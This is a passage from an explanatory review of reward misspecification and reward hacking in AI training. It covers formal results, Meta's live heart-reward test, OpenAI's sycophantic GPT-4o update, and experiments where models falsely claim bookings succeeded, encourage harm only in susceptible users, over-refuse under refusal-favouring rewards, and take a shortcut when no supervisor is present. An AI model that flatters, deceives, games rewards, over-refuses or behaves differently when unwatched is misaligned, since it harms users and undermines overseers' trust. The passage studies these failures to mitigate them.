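An objective can also omit something people value, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much damage this can do. In their model, the world is described by a list of attributes, all of which people value. The attributes draw on shared resources, such as users' attention, which limits how much of them the world can contain. The designer includes only some of the attributes in the objective, and the system changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as possible.

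In their example, a feed has four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community wellbeing. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only ad revenue and engagement quality, because diversity is expensive to measure and wellbeing is extremely hard to measure. The table shows a feed in which the included attributes start low and then rise equally.

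| Stage | Ad revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Highest utility | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.8 | 2.0 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest objective | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the feed had given too little weight to revenue and engagement quality. But late in the process, raising the objective by the last 0.6 points reduces utility by 3.4.

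Adding a harm penalty is like including one more attribute in the objective. If the objective also included diversity, the feed would end with 5.8 for each of the three included attributes and a utility of 17.3, only slightly below its starting value. But wellbeing would still end at zero, because the objective would leave it out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a final state, every unnamed attribute will be at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise a named attribute. In the feed example, the loss is limited because pushing diversity below zero would use up resources again.

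Utility can become arbitrarily low if at least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough and if, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, the second condition means that moving too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns satisfy this condition under some further assumptions. Utility and resource use must both be sums of separate terms for each attribute, each additional unit of any attribute must use at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained per unit of resources must shrink towards zero as the attribute grows.

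For instance, suppose engagement e and wellbeing w can add up to at most zero, and utility is −exp(−e) − exp(−w). Utility is −2 when e = 0 and w = 0, about −20 when e = 3 and w = −3, and about −148 when e = 5 and w = −5. It falls because each extra unit of engagement adds less utility than the one before, while each lost unit of wellbeing subtracts more.

A critic would probably attack the assumption that lowering an attribute the objective omits always allows a further gain in one it includes, however low the omitted one has already fallen. A feed might gain clicks by making its users somewhat anxious, but users in despair may stop opening it. Diversity can't fall any further once a feed has only one topic, and users might find even that tolerable. The model also requires the system to optimise fully, while real training stops at some point. So the model gives a good reason to expect that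 optimisation will eventually sacrifice whatever the objective omits, but a much weaker reason to expect unlimited harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that holding constant every attribute the objective leaves out would solve the problem, since any gain in the objective would then be a gain in utility. Side-effect penalties designed for robots are a similar approach. This is difficult because the system must avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

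Their other remedy is to revise the objective as the world changes. At each revision, the designer names the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. In the feed example, these are revenue and engagement quality until all four attributes reach 5, when the designer should stop. This works only if the system never wastes resources and if it changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer can revise the objective. If a harm took six months to appear, the system would have to change the world very slowly.

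### Strong incentives on the measurable task

Economists had found a related problem without assuming unlimited optimisation. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who asks a worker to do several tasks, some hard to measure. When the tasks compete for effort, high pay for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. The employer may do better with a weaker incentive or a fixed wage, even with a good measure of output. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts their example of schools that pay teachers a salary instead of a bonus for test scores, so that teachers don't neglect creative problem-solving.

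Suppose a teacher puts effort a into test preparation and effort b into problem-solving, and the school pays her a bonus of p for each unit of test preparation. She maximises

p·a + 6(a + b) − ½a² − ½b² − ½ab

She gets 6 units of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, and the squared terms make effort increasingly tiring. The last term makes the tasks substitutes, since more effort on one makes the other more tiring. Her best choice is a = 4 + 4p/3 and b = 4 − 2p/3. If pupils need both kinds of teaching, so that their benefit is a × b, the results are:

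| Bonus | Test preparation | Problem-solving | Benefit to pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps pupils, but one twice as large leaves them no better off than no bonus, and the largest leaves them much worse off, even though test preparation has tripled. If the pupils' benefit were a + 3b, it would equal 16 − 2p/3, and any bonus would leave them worse off.

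A chatbot's replies have limited space, and its users have limited attention. A heavy penalty on harms that are easy to recognise, such as dangerous instructions, could fill replies with warnings and leave less room to ask the question that would reveal a user's growing dependence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* points out that designers often fail to notice that they have set several tasks. For example, they ask a robot to fetch coffee but also want it to avoid hurting anyone in the break room. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to AI on the grounds that the structure of the performance metric is unusually transparent there. A developer can read the formula and list what it leaves out, at least the omissions somebody has thought of.

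Whether an imperfect penalty leaves users worse off depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) contrasts substitutes, which compete, with complements, where effort on one task makes another easier. If the tasks are complements, an incentive on the measurable one also helps the unmeasured one. The ORPG experiment on general instructions looked more like complements, since the gradients for usefulness and harmlessness were mostly aligned. Nobody yet knows which case applies to slow harms.

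### Why almost every proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimise however training proceeds. They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the policy's expected total reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

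Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan.

That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 10% of the time. The second robot scores higher on the proxy, 1.1 to 1, but the owner gets 2 from the first and 1.1 from the second.

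In general, when a policy can set the probability of each action freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and the true objective use different relative weights, some small change in behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that this remains true among policies that score well on the proxy, and among those that rarely act at random, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

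For any finite list of policies, by contrast, they prove that there is always some unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true objective. This result applies to a developer choosing among five finished models, but not to training a chatbot, which adjusts probabilities continuously. Even when choosing among finished models, the developer has no guarantee from the theorem that the score they happen to have is such a proxy.

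The definition is so strict that excellent and terrible harm scores both fail it. It also counts pairs of policies that training is unlikely to encounter. Skalse and colleagues concede that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a policy that did so would count against the dishwashing reward. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice. They conclude that developers should restrict the possible policies or limit optimisation, and should validate a trained policy before deploying it.

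### How far to push before stopping

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several papers that propose limiting optimisation power. One of them, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), explains why the true reward often rises before it falls, and derives a rule for when to stop optimising.

Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each situation and gives later steps less weight. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies whose occupancy measures lie further in that direction receive more reward. The angle between two reward functions therefore measures how much they differ, and if it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

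Training starts inside the solid and moves roughly in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to follow that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a chatbot's accuracy and flattery both start at 0 when training begins. Training optimises user approval, a proxy equal to accuracy plus flattery, while the true reward is accuracy minus 0.2 times flattery. The model's knowledge limits accuracy to 1, but flattery can reach 6. Training first raises both equally until each reaches 1, where approval is 2 and the true reward is 0.8. After that, training adds only flattery. When flattery reaches 6, approval is 7 and the true reward is −0.2, which is lower than at the start.

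The stopping rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's reward vector)

In the example, the angle θ is about 56° and the proxy's vector has a length of √2, which gives a threshold of about 1.18. Once only flattery is rising, approval increases by 1 for each unit of distance. This is below the threshold, so training stops at the turn, where the true reward peaks. A developer who believed that the angle was at most 40° would get a threshold of 0.91, and training would continue to the bad ending.

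The rule allows for every true reward within the angle, so it can stop training while the actual true reward is still rising. If mild flattery were good for users and the true reward were accuracy plus 0.2 times flattery, a developer who still used an angle of 56° would stop at 1.2 and miss a possible 2.2.

Karwowski and colleagues tested whether optimising a proxy reward can eventually lower the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, and generated pairs of true and proxy rewards at random. In 19.3% of about 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its peak. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, and a true reward below its peak can still be higher than it was at the start. Early stopping prevented the drop in every case, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Since about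 four fifths of the cases had no drop to prevent, early stopping makes sense mainly when a drop would be very harmful.

One suggestion is to estimate the angle θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements of the true reward. To judge wellbeing, an expert would have to know how users' lives turned out. If the estimate of θ is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

### A guarantee for policies near the reference policy

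*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a weaker requirement for a proxy than Skalse and colleagues did. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward only across the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. This matches how designers choose proxies. For example, average speed is a reasonable measure of traffic flow while people drive normally, even though a fleet of automated cars could raise the average by blocking the on-ramps to a motorway. The paper defines reward hacking as a case where a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

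If the correlation is r, they prove that

(true gain) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the reference policy, and the two σs are the standard deviations of the rewards under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. Each pair of situation and action has a ratio, which is its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the reference policy. χ² is the average of this ratio over the pairs that occur under the new policy, minus 1.

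The harm score with a reliability of 0.4 has a correlation of √0.4, or about 0.63, with true harm. Suppose the new policy gives only the better-scoring half of the reference policy's answers, each twice as often. The ratio is 2 and χ² is 1. With normally distributed scores, measured harm falls by 0.80 standard deviations and the deduction is 0.77, so the guaranteed reduction in true harm is only 0.04 standard deviations. If the new policy gives only the best-scoring tenth of the answers, χ² is 9. Measured harm falls by 1.75 standard deviations but the deduction is 2.32, so no reduction in true harm is guaranteed.

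If the errors were normally distributed, true harm would fall by about 0.5 standard deviations in the first case and 1.1 in the second. The bound is so conservative because it must hold for every pattern of error with the same correlation, including the rare ten-unit errors that make an average answer look extremely safe.

The theorem leads to a new training objective:

maximise (proxy reward) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

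Here λ is the weight on moving away from the reference policy, and it is smaller for a proxy with a higher correlation. The proxy's weight on harm also affects this correlation. If task score and true harm are unrelated under the reference policy, the weight of 1.2 from the reliability example gives a higher correlation with what users want than the face-value weight of 3.

RLHF already uses a KL penalty for a similar purpose, but that penalty can stay small even when a rare output becomes much more common. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsensical answer once in a million times, and training raises its probability to 1%. The answer is now 10,000 times as likely. This adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, which uses the logarithm of that ratio, but it adds 100 to the χ² divergence. If a reward model's worst errors are on answers that the reference policy almost never gives, a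 χ² penalty is much more effective than a KL penalty at limiting how far training exploits them.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare occupancy measures, whereas a standard KL penalty compares action probabilities in each situation. In their simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy by the standard comparison, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. They prove that no penalty of this general kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement.

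The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot trained on one prompt and one reply at a time, but they differ once training covers a long series of exchanges. Each reply to the woman who asks about her friends might closely resemble the reference model's replies, even if six months of such replies left her in a very different state.

### How the guarantee performed in tests

Laidlaw and colleagues tested five settings in which the proxy reward had a known flaw. The traffic proxy rewarded speed instead of short commutes, the pandemic proxy left out the political cost of lockdown decisions, and the diabetes proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. In a small grid world, a robot meant to water tomatoes could stand in a sprinkler, which made every plant appear watered. For a language model, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true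 reward (higher is better).

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
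| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the reference policy in all five settings. The χ² penalty on occupancy (how often each situation occurs) improved on the reference policy in all five, while the KL penalty on actions did slightly worse than the reference policy in the diabetes simulation. Comparing occupancy rather than actions helped more consistently than using χ² rather than KL. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy did best, at −10.24.

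These figures use the penalty weight that worked best for each method according to the true reward, which a developer normally can't see. The χ² penalty on occupancy also did well over a wider range of weights, so a developer might not need to choose the weight precisely. For the language model, the "true" reward was itself a reward model that training could exploit, so the researchers didn't train on it directly.

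To use the guarantee for wellbeing, a developer would need to estimate r from a sample of the reference policy's conversations and trustworthy measurements of how those users fared. That correlation might be no higher than about 0.2, the figure one social media platform reported for its predictions of survey answers, which are themselves only a proxy. At r = 0.2 the deduction is 0.98 × √χ². The gain in the proxy can never exceed √χ², so almost no improvement can be guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation below 1 there are settings where a better policy exists and scores higher on the proxy, yet the bound stays at or below zero for every policy it covers.

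Staying near the reference policy also means forgoing improvements that the reference policy rarely or never makes. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulations, but about 11% in the pandemic simulation. As with RAD, a reference policy that already harms its users is a poor starting point.

If the reference model suggests phoning a friend in one of every 10,000 conversations like the woman's, a new policy that suggests it in half of them would have a χ² of about 2,500, measured on those conversations alone. With a correlation of 0.63, the deduction would be about 39 standard deviations, far more than any ordinary improvement in the score could offset. The deduction would be just as large if the rare reply exploited an error in the harm score.

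## What happened when models were trained on approval and safety scores

Two companies have published accounts of adding users' approval to the training objective of a chatbot already in public use. Researchers have also trained models on approval or safety scores outside any product. They can examine failures more closely in these experiments, but language models usually simulate the users and often judge the results.

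### Meta's live test of hearts as a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were slightly better at predicting which new users would still be active in their second week.

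Meta trained a reward model on a million replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score for a version had a correlation of 0.95 with how often that version received hearts. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions on this score, so the correlation doesn't show how well the score would predict hearts for a version trained to increase it.

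The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
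| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | −4% | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | −16% | +28% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. The interval for the moderate version's gain runs from under 1% to nearly 19%, and it should probably be wider, because the calculation treats prompts as independent even though Meta randomised by user and one user can send many.

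The models learned to be more cheerful, use more exclamation marks and ask about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. One retrained model answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

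Han and colleagues noticed the increase in goodbyes by reading conversations and counting the word "bye", since the 28% rise in hearts looked like a success. The goodbyes explain very little of that rise. If a reply with "bye" gets hearts at twice the usual rate, increasing the share of such replies by 2.1 percentage points would raise the overall rate by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone, and the test could not show whether that tone was good for anyone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where dependence on a chatbot seems especially likely to develop.

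The reward model also gave low scores to some correct refusals, because people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct the bias. But each reward had its own prompts, and the safety reward scored only answers to adversarial ones. The weights therefore didn't balance approval against safety within a single answer, as λ does in a weighted sum. If an ordinary user asked for reassurance, the objective didn't score whether reassuring them was safe.

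The paper's summary says training increased hearts by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". That claim is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in helpfulness, though it describes the moderate version more fairly. For future work, the team suggests optimising hearts only among answers with a high helpfulness score, which would replace the weighted sum with a limit.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

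OpenAI has not published the weights of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in some detail how the update got through review. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI initially assessed that these changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

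Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but their effects could have added up. Suppose the primary reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. The candid answer still scores higher with any one or two of the changes, but with all three the flattering answer is ahead by 0.04, and training starts to favour it.

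The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Such A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had pushed the model towards thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to do well on these measures, and the A/B test was not much of an independent check.

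Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

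OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That may not be enough, because a person can be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always takes their side. In its later statement, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, and to block a launch over testers' concerns even if the A/B results were good. This seems more useful, since the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI reports having had before the launch.

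The episode shows that a widely used product became sycophantic after a change in training that included user ratings, but not how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. OpenAI says only that they "likely" amplified it, and gives no results from training the same model without them.

### Simulated users who rewarded bad advice

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried a more extreme version of the same idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Approval was the only reward, with no separate score for helpfulness or safety. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, labelled the highest-rated ones as good and the lowest-rated ones as bad, and trained the model on them.

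In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give poor ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, such as by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In a therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when simulated users wanted support for it.

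Most real people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users susceptible to such encouragement. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving everyone else ordinary advice. A tester who talked to the model as 100 randomly chosen users would have had a 13% chance of including no susceptible ones.

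Williams and colleagues could detect the pattern because they had created the two groups and knew which harms to look for. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model, and sometimes better. Adding safety examples throughout training improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training was more effective, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

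The background text gave the model an unusually clear clue about whom to target, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Events since then support part of their warning. In OpenAI's GPT-4o update, user approval apparently contributed to harmful agreement in a real product, and Meta's live test led to a milder form of gaming. Neither company reported whether its model treated susceptible users differently, so the evidence for targeting still comes from simulation.

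### Rewards that favour refusing

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that safety scores can go wrong in the other direction. They trained models that answer questions about images, using versions of Qwen3-VL with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. In the simplest set-up, a program checked each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" and assigned points according to the request's label, which the model didn't see.

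| Request | Points for refusing | Points for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

The points already determine how much a harmful answer matters compared with an unnecessary refusal, so there is no separate λ. Suppose the model estimates that a request is risky with probability p and otherwise benign. Refusing earns 4.5p − 1.5 points on average, and answering earns 1.5 − 4.5p, so refusing is better when p is above one third.

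A length penalty further favours refusal. Each word subtracts 0.01 points, so a 150-word answer loses 1.4 points more than a 10-word refusal. This lowers the risk of harm at which refusing scores higher than answering to about 18%. A model would therefore maximise its reward by refusing a request that had an 80% chance of being harmless.

The researchers chose these points to create an incentive to refuse, and the models responded to it. After training, a much larger model judged whether each reply gamed the reward, for instance by refusing without good reason or giving a generic answer. It flagged 42.6% of replies from the smallest model and 18.3% from the largest. When the training and test data included ambiguous requests, the smallest model's rate rose to 48.1%.

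To find out whether training had caused this, Yao and colleagues looked separately at replies that earned a higher reward than the model's replies had before reinforcement learning. In several set-ups, gaming was even more common among these than among replies overall, so the program was giving higher rewards to many replies that the judge considered failures.

A second reward removed the bonus for refusing ambiguous requests and gave credit for using the same words as a reference answer. Gaming fell to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest. The largest model's replies improved by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 10, but 26.4% of them were worse than before.

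The third reward was meant to make models use the image. It added points for mentioning things on a list of what the image contained:

0.75 × √(share of listed items mentioned)

The average list had 19 items, so mentioning one earned about 0.17 points. Another term penalised words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer, but it couldn't detect a false claim made entirely from permitted words. If the list included "woman" and "knife", a reply about a woman with a knife would get credit for both, even if the knife was on a table across the room. Gaming became more common at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. With 320 test requests, that is only 7 to 11 replies per model, so the consistent direction is better evidence than the size of any single difference.

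A separate task about charts used the large judge model instead of a word list to check the use of evidence, and gaming fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison involved two different tasks. The same judge also supplied the reward for charts and measured the result, so part of the improvement may reflect that judge's biases.

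### A hidden score that training can't see

In a simple game, the designer can know exactly what counts as success. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) relies on this, using a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. In some of the games, the agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score measures what the designer wanted. Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the visible reward alone.

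In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it gets points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models instead stepped back and forth over one tile. The two largest ended with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, while completing laps is worth about 50.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger model with no training on the game, completed laps. Its hidden score was 48, but its visible reward was 24. On these figures, the visible reward was nearly the same for doing the task as for going nowhere. GPT-5-mini, also without training on the game, fell into a similar loop and continued even after noting in its reasoning that it was going back and forth.

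Absent Supervisor more closely resembles a harm penalty. A short route to the goal crosses a tile that brings a punishment only if a supervisor is present, but the agent must behave the same way in either case to do well on the hidden score. The models settled on the shortcut before trying the safe route. The 14-billion-parameter model had a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25 when its training run ended for lack of budget. A harm penalty that covered only some conversations could create a similar incentive if a chatbot could tell which conversations were covered.

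Before training, all the models had scored poorly with no such gap, so training produced it. Çağatan and Zhao then tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the model to explore, showing it more of its past moves and rewarding randomness in its outputs, but none of these changes solved the problem. Training can reinforce a good strategy only if the model tries it, and these models found an easy source of points too soon. The changes also left the visible reward as it was, so they don't show what a better reward would have achieved.

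Even an exact hidden score can be misleading about why a model behaved well. In another game, the agent is supposed to accept the risk of being switched off on a certain tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about the maximum because it misidentified the tile as an object to collect.

### Rewarding harmful thoughts and safe answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training addressed over-refusal by multiplying scores for helpfulness and safety. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) instead proposed two opposing rewards, one for a model's written reasoning and one for its answer. Kim and Kumar thought that exploring how a request might be harmful would make a model better at recognising when it wasn't.

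The training signal came from a moderation program that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. On harmful prompts, the reward was the reasoning's harmfulness score, capped at 0.3, plus 1 minus the answer's harmfulness score. Reasoning rated 0.5 followed by an answer rated 0.1 would therefore get 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Harmless prompts had a separate reward for helpfulness.

The first version applied this total to every word of the reasoning and the answer. The answers soon got about the highest safety score the program could give, so the remaining differences in reward came mostly from the reasoning. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the model's answers to those prompts became less helpful.

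The second version ignored attempts whose answers were already as safe as possible. The reward was meant to encourage more harmful reasoning, but the reasoning became less harmful. Harmful reasoning and harmful answers tended to occur together in the starting model, so training it towards safer answers also reduced the harm in its reasoning.

In the third version, the program applied the reasoning reward only to the words of the reasoning and the answer reward only to the words of the answer, and it normalised the two rewards separately. The reasoning became moderately more harmful while the answers stayed safe. The researchers could diagnose the earlier failures because they had tracked reasoning and answers separately throughout.

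Each model received a combined score for how often it resisted attempts to extract harmful answers and how often it answered harmless prompts that looked dangerous. The final model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for a version trained only on the safety of its answers and 0.910 for one trained on the summed rewards.

The combined score is the quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squared safety and compliance rates. This is an odd choice for a study of over-refusal because it favours uneven results. A model that refused everything would get 1 for safety and 0 for compliance, for a combined score of 0.707, which is higher than the 0.70 for a model that got 0.70 on both. The combined score therefore can't show by itself how much over-refusal fell. The compliance rate also counts any answer that isn't a refusal, including a useless one.

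In another test, Kim and Kumar inserted harmful text at the start of each model's reasoning and checked whether the final answer was still safe. Their model scored 0.901 on one set of prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model trained only on answer safety. The moderation program that supplied the training reward also scored this test, so it would have missed any harm it overlooked during training. The reasoning can contain harmful details that the answer leaves out, so a company using this method would probably have to hide the reasoning from users.

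### Penalties written while training is under way

The repairs so far rely on someone choosing the right scores before training begins. Dynalize adds penalties as new habits appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026, tested it on counselling and story writing, using this reward:

reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply to the reply)

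At each training step, the policy generates 512 replies. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of them along with their scores, looks for bad habits that training is reinforcing, and describes each one. A further check removes descriptions that overlap with existing penalties, and at most one new penalty joins the active list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the list. The program drops any penalty that none of the sampled replies triggers.

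The counselling reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model on readers' preferences. The researchers trained one model on each reward alone and another with Dynalize, then tested them on two outside benchmarks. MindEval scores counselling from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench scores creative writing from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
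|---|---|---|
| Counselling: reward model's score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling: best MindEval score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: MindEval score late in training | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories: reward model's score late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories: best EQ-Bench score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories: EQ-Bench score late in training | 56.0 | 60.8 |

When training included no penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising after the benchmark scores had started to fall. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In one conversation, a man said that meeting his wife for ice cream after her dental appointment had made him smile. The model trained on the reward alone asked what she had been like "on that first date", while the Dynalize model asked whether they had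 gone somewhere special.

GLM 5.2 could detect such habits because it read many replies together. One reply that starts with "Okay" is harmless, so a score for single replies provides no basis for penalising it. But GLM 5.2 reads one batch of replies to different conversations, and each penalty must be checkable in a single reply, so Dynalize would probably miss the growing dependence of the woman who asks about her friends every night.

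Some of the 20 penalties for counselling are also debatable. One applies when the chatbot introduces an observation with a phrase such as "tell me if this misses the mark", though a therapist might well want to invite correction this way. The reward model learned from psychologists' preferences, but a language model can add a penalty that overrides them without a clinician's approval. The penalty weight of 0.5, which Baldo and colleagues used for both tasks, is also questionable. The reward models' average scores were about 1 for counselling and 12 for stories, so the same penalty may have mattered much less for stories.

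An alternative is to correct the reward model itself. In a counselling experiment, adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits barely changed the reward model's accuracy on a test set, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A policy trained on the new reward model raised the score in other ways, and its benchmark results again rose and then fell. Training on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient gave the same pattern. Adding Dynalize improved benchmark results in both experiments.

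### How far the counselling benchmark can be trusted

MindEval is a proxy for good counselling. One language model plays a patient from one of 50 profiles for ten turns, and another rates the conversation. To save money, Baldo and colleagues used GLM 5.2 for both roles, although it had also written the penalties. Three of the five researchers had helped to create the benchmark.

Two other models rated the same conversations, and Dynalize came out ahead by similar or larger margins, so the result is unlikely to depend on one judge's preferences. However, GLM 5.2 played the patient in all of these conversations, so the check can't show how real patients would have responded.

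About half the gain in the overall score came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid formulaic language. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while the score for clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. Most of the penalties target wordiness and formulaic phrasing, so the largest improvement was in the quality they address most directly.

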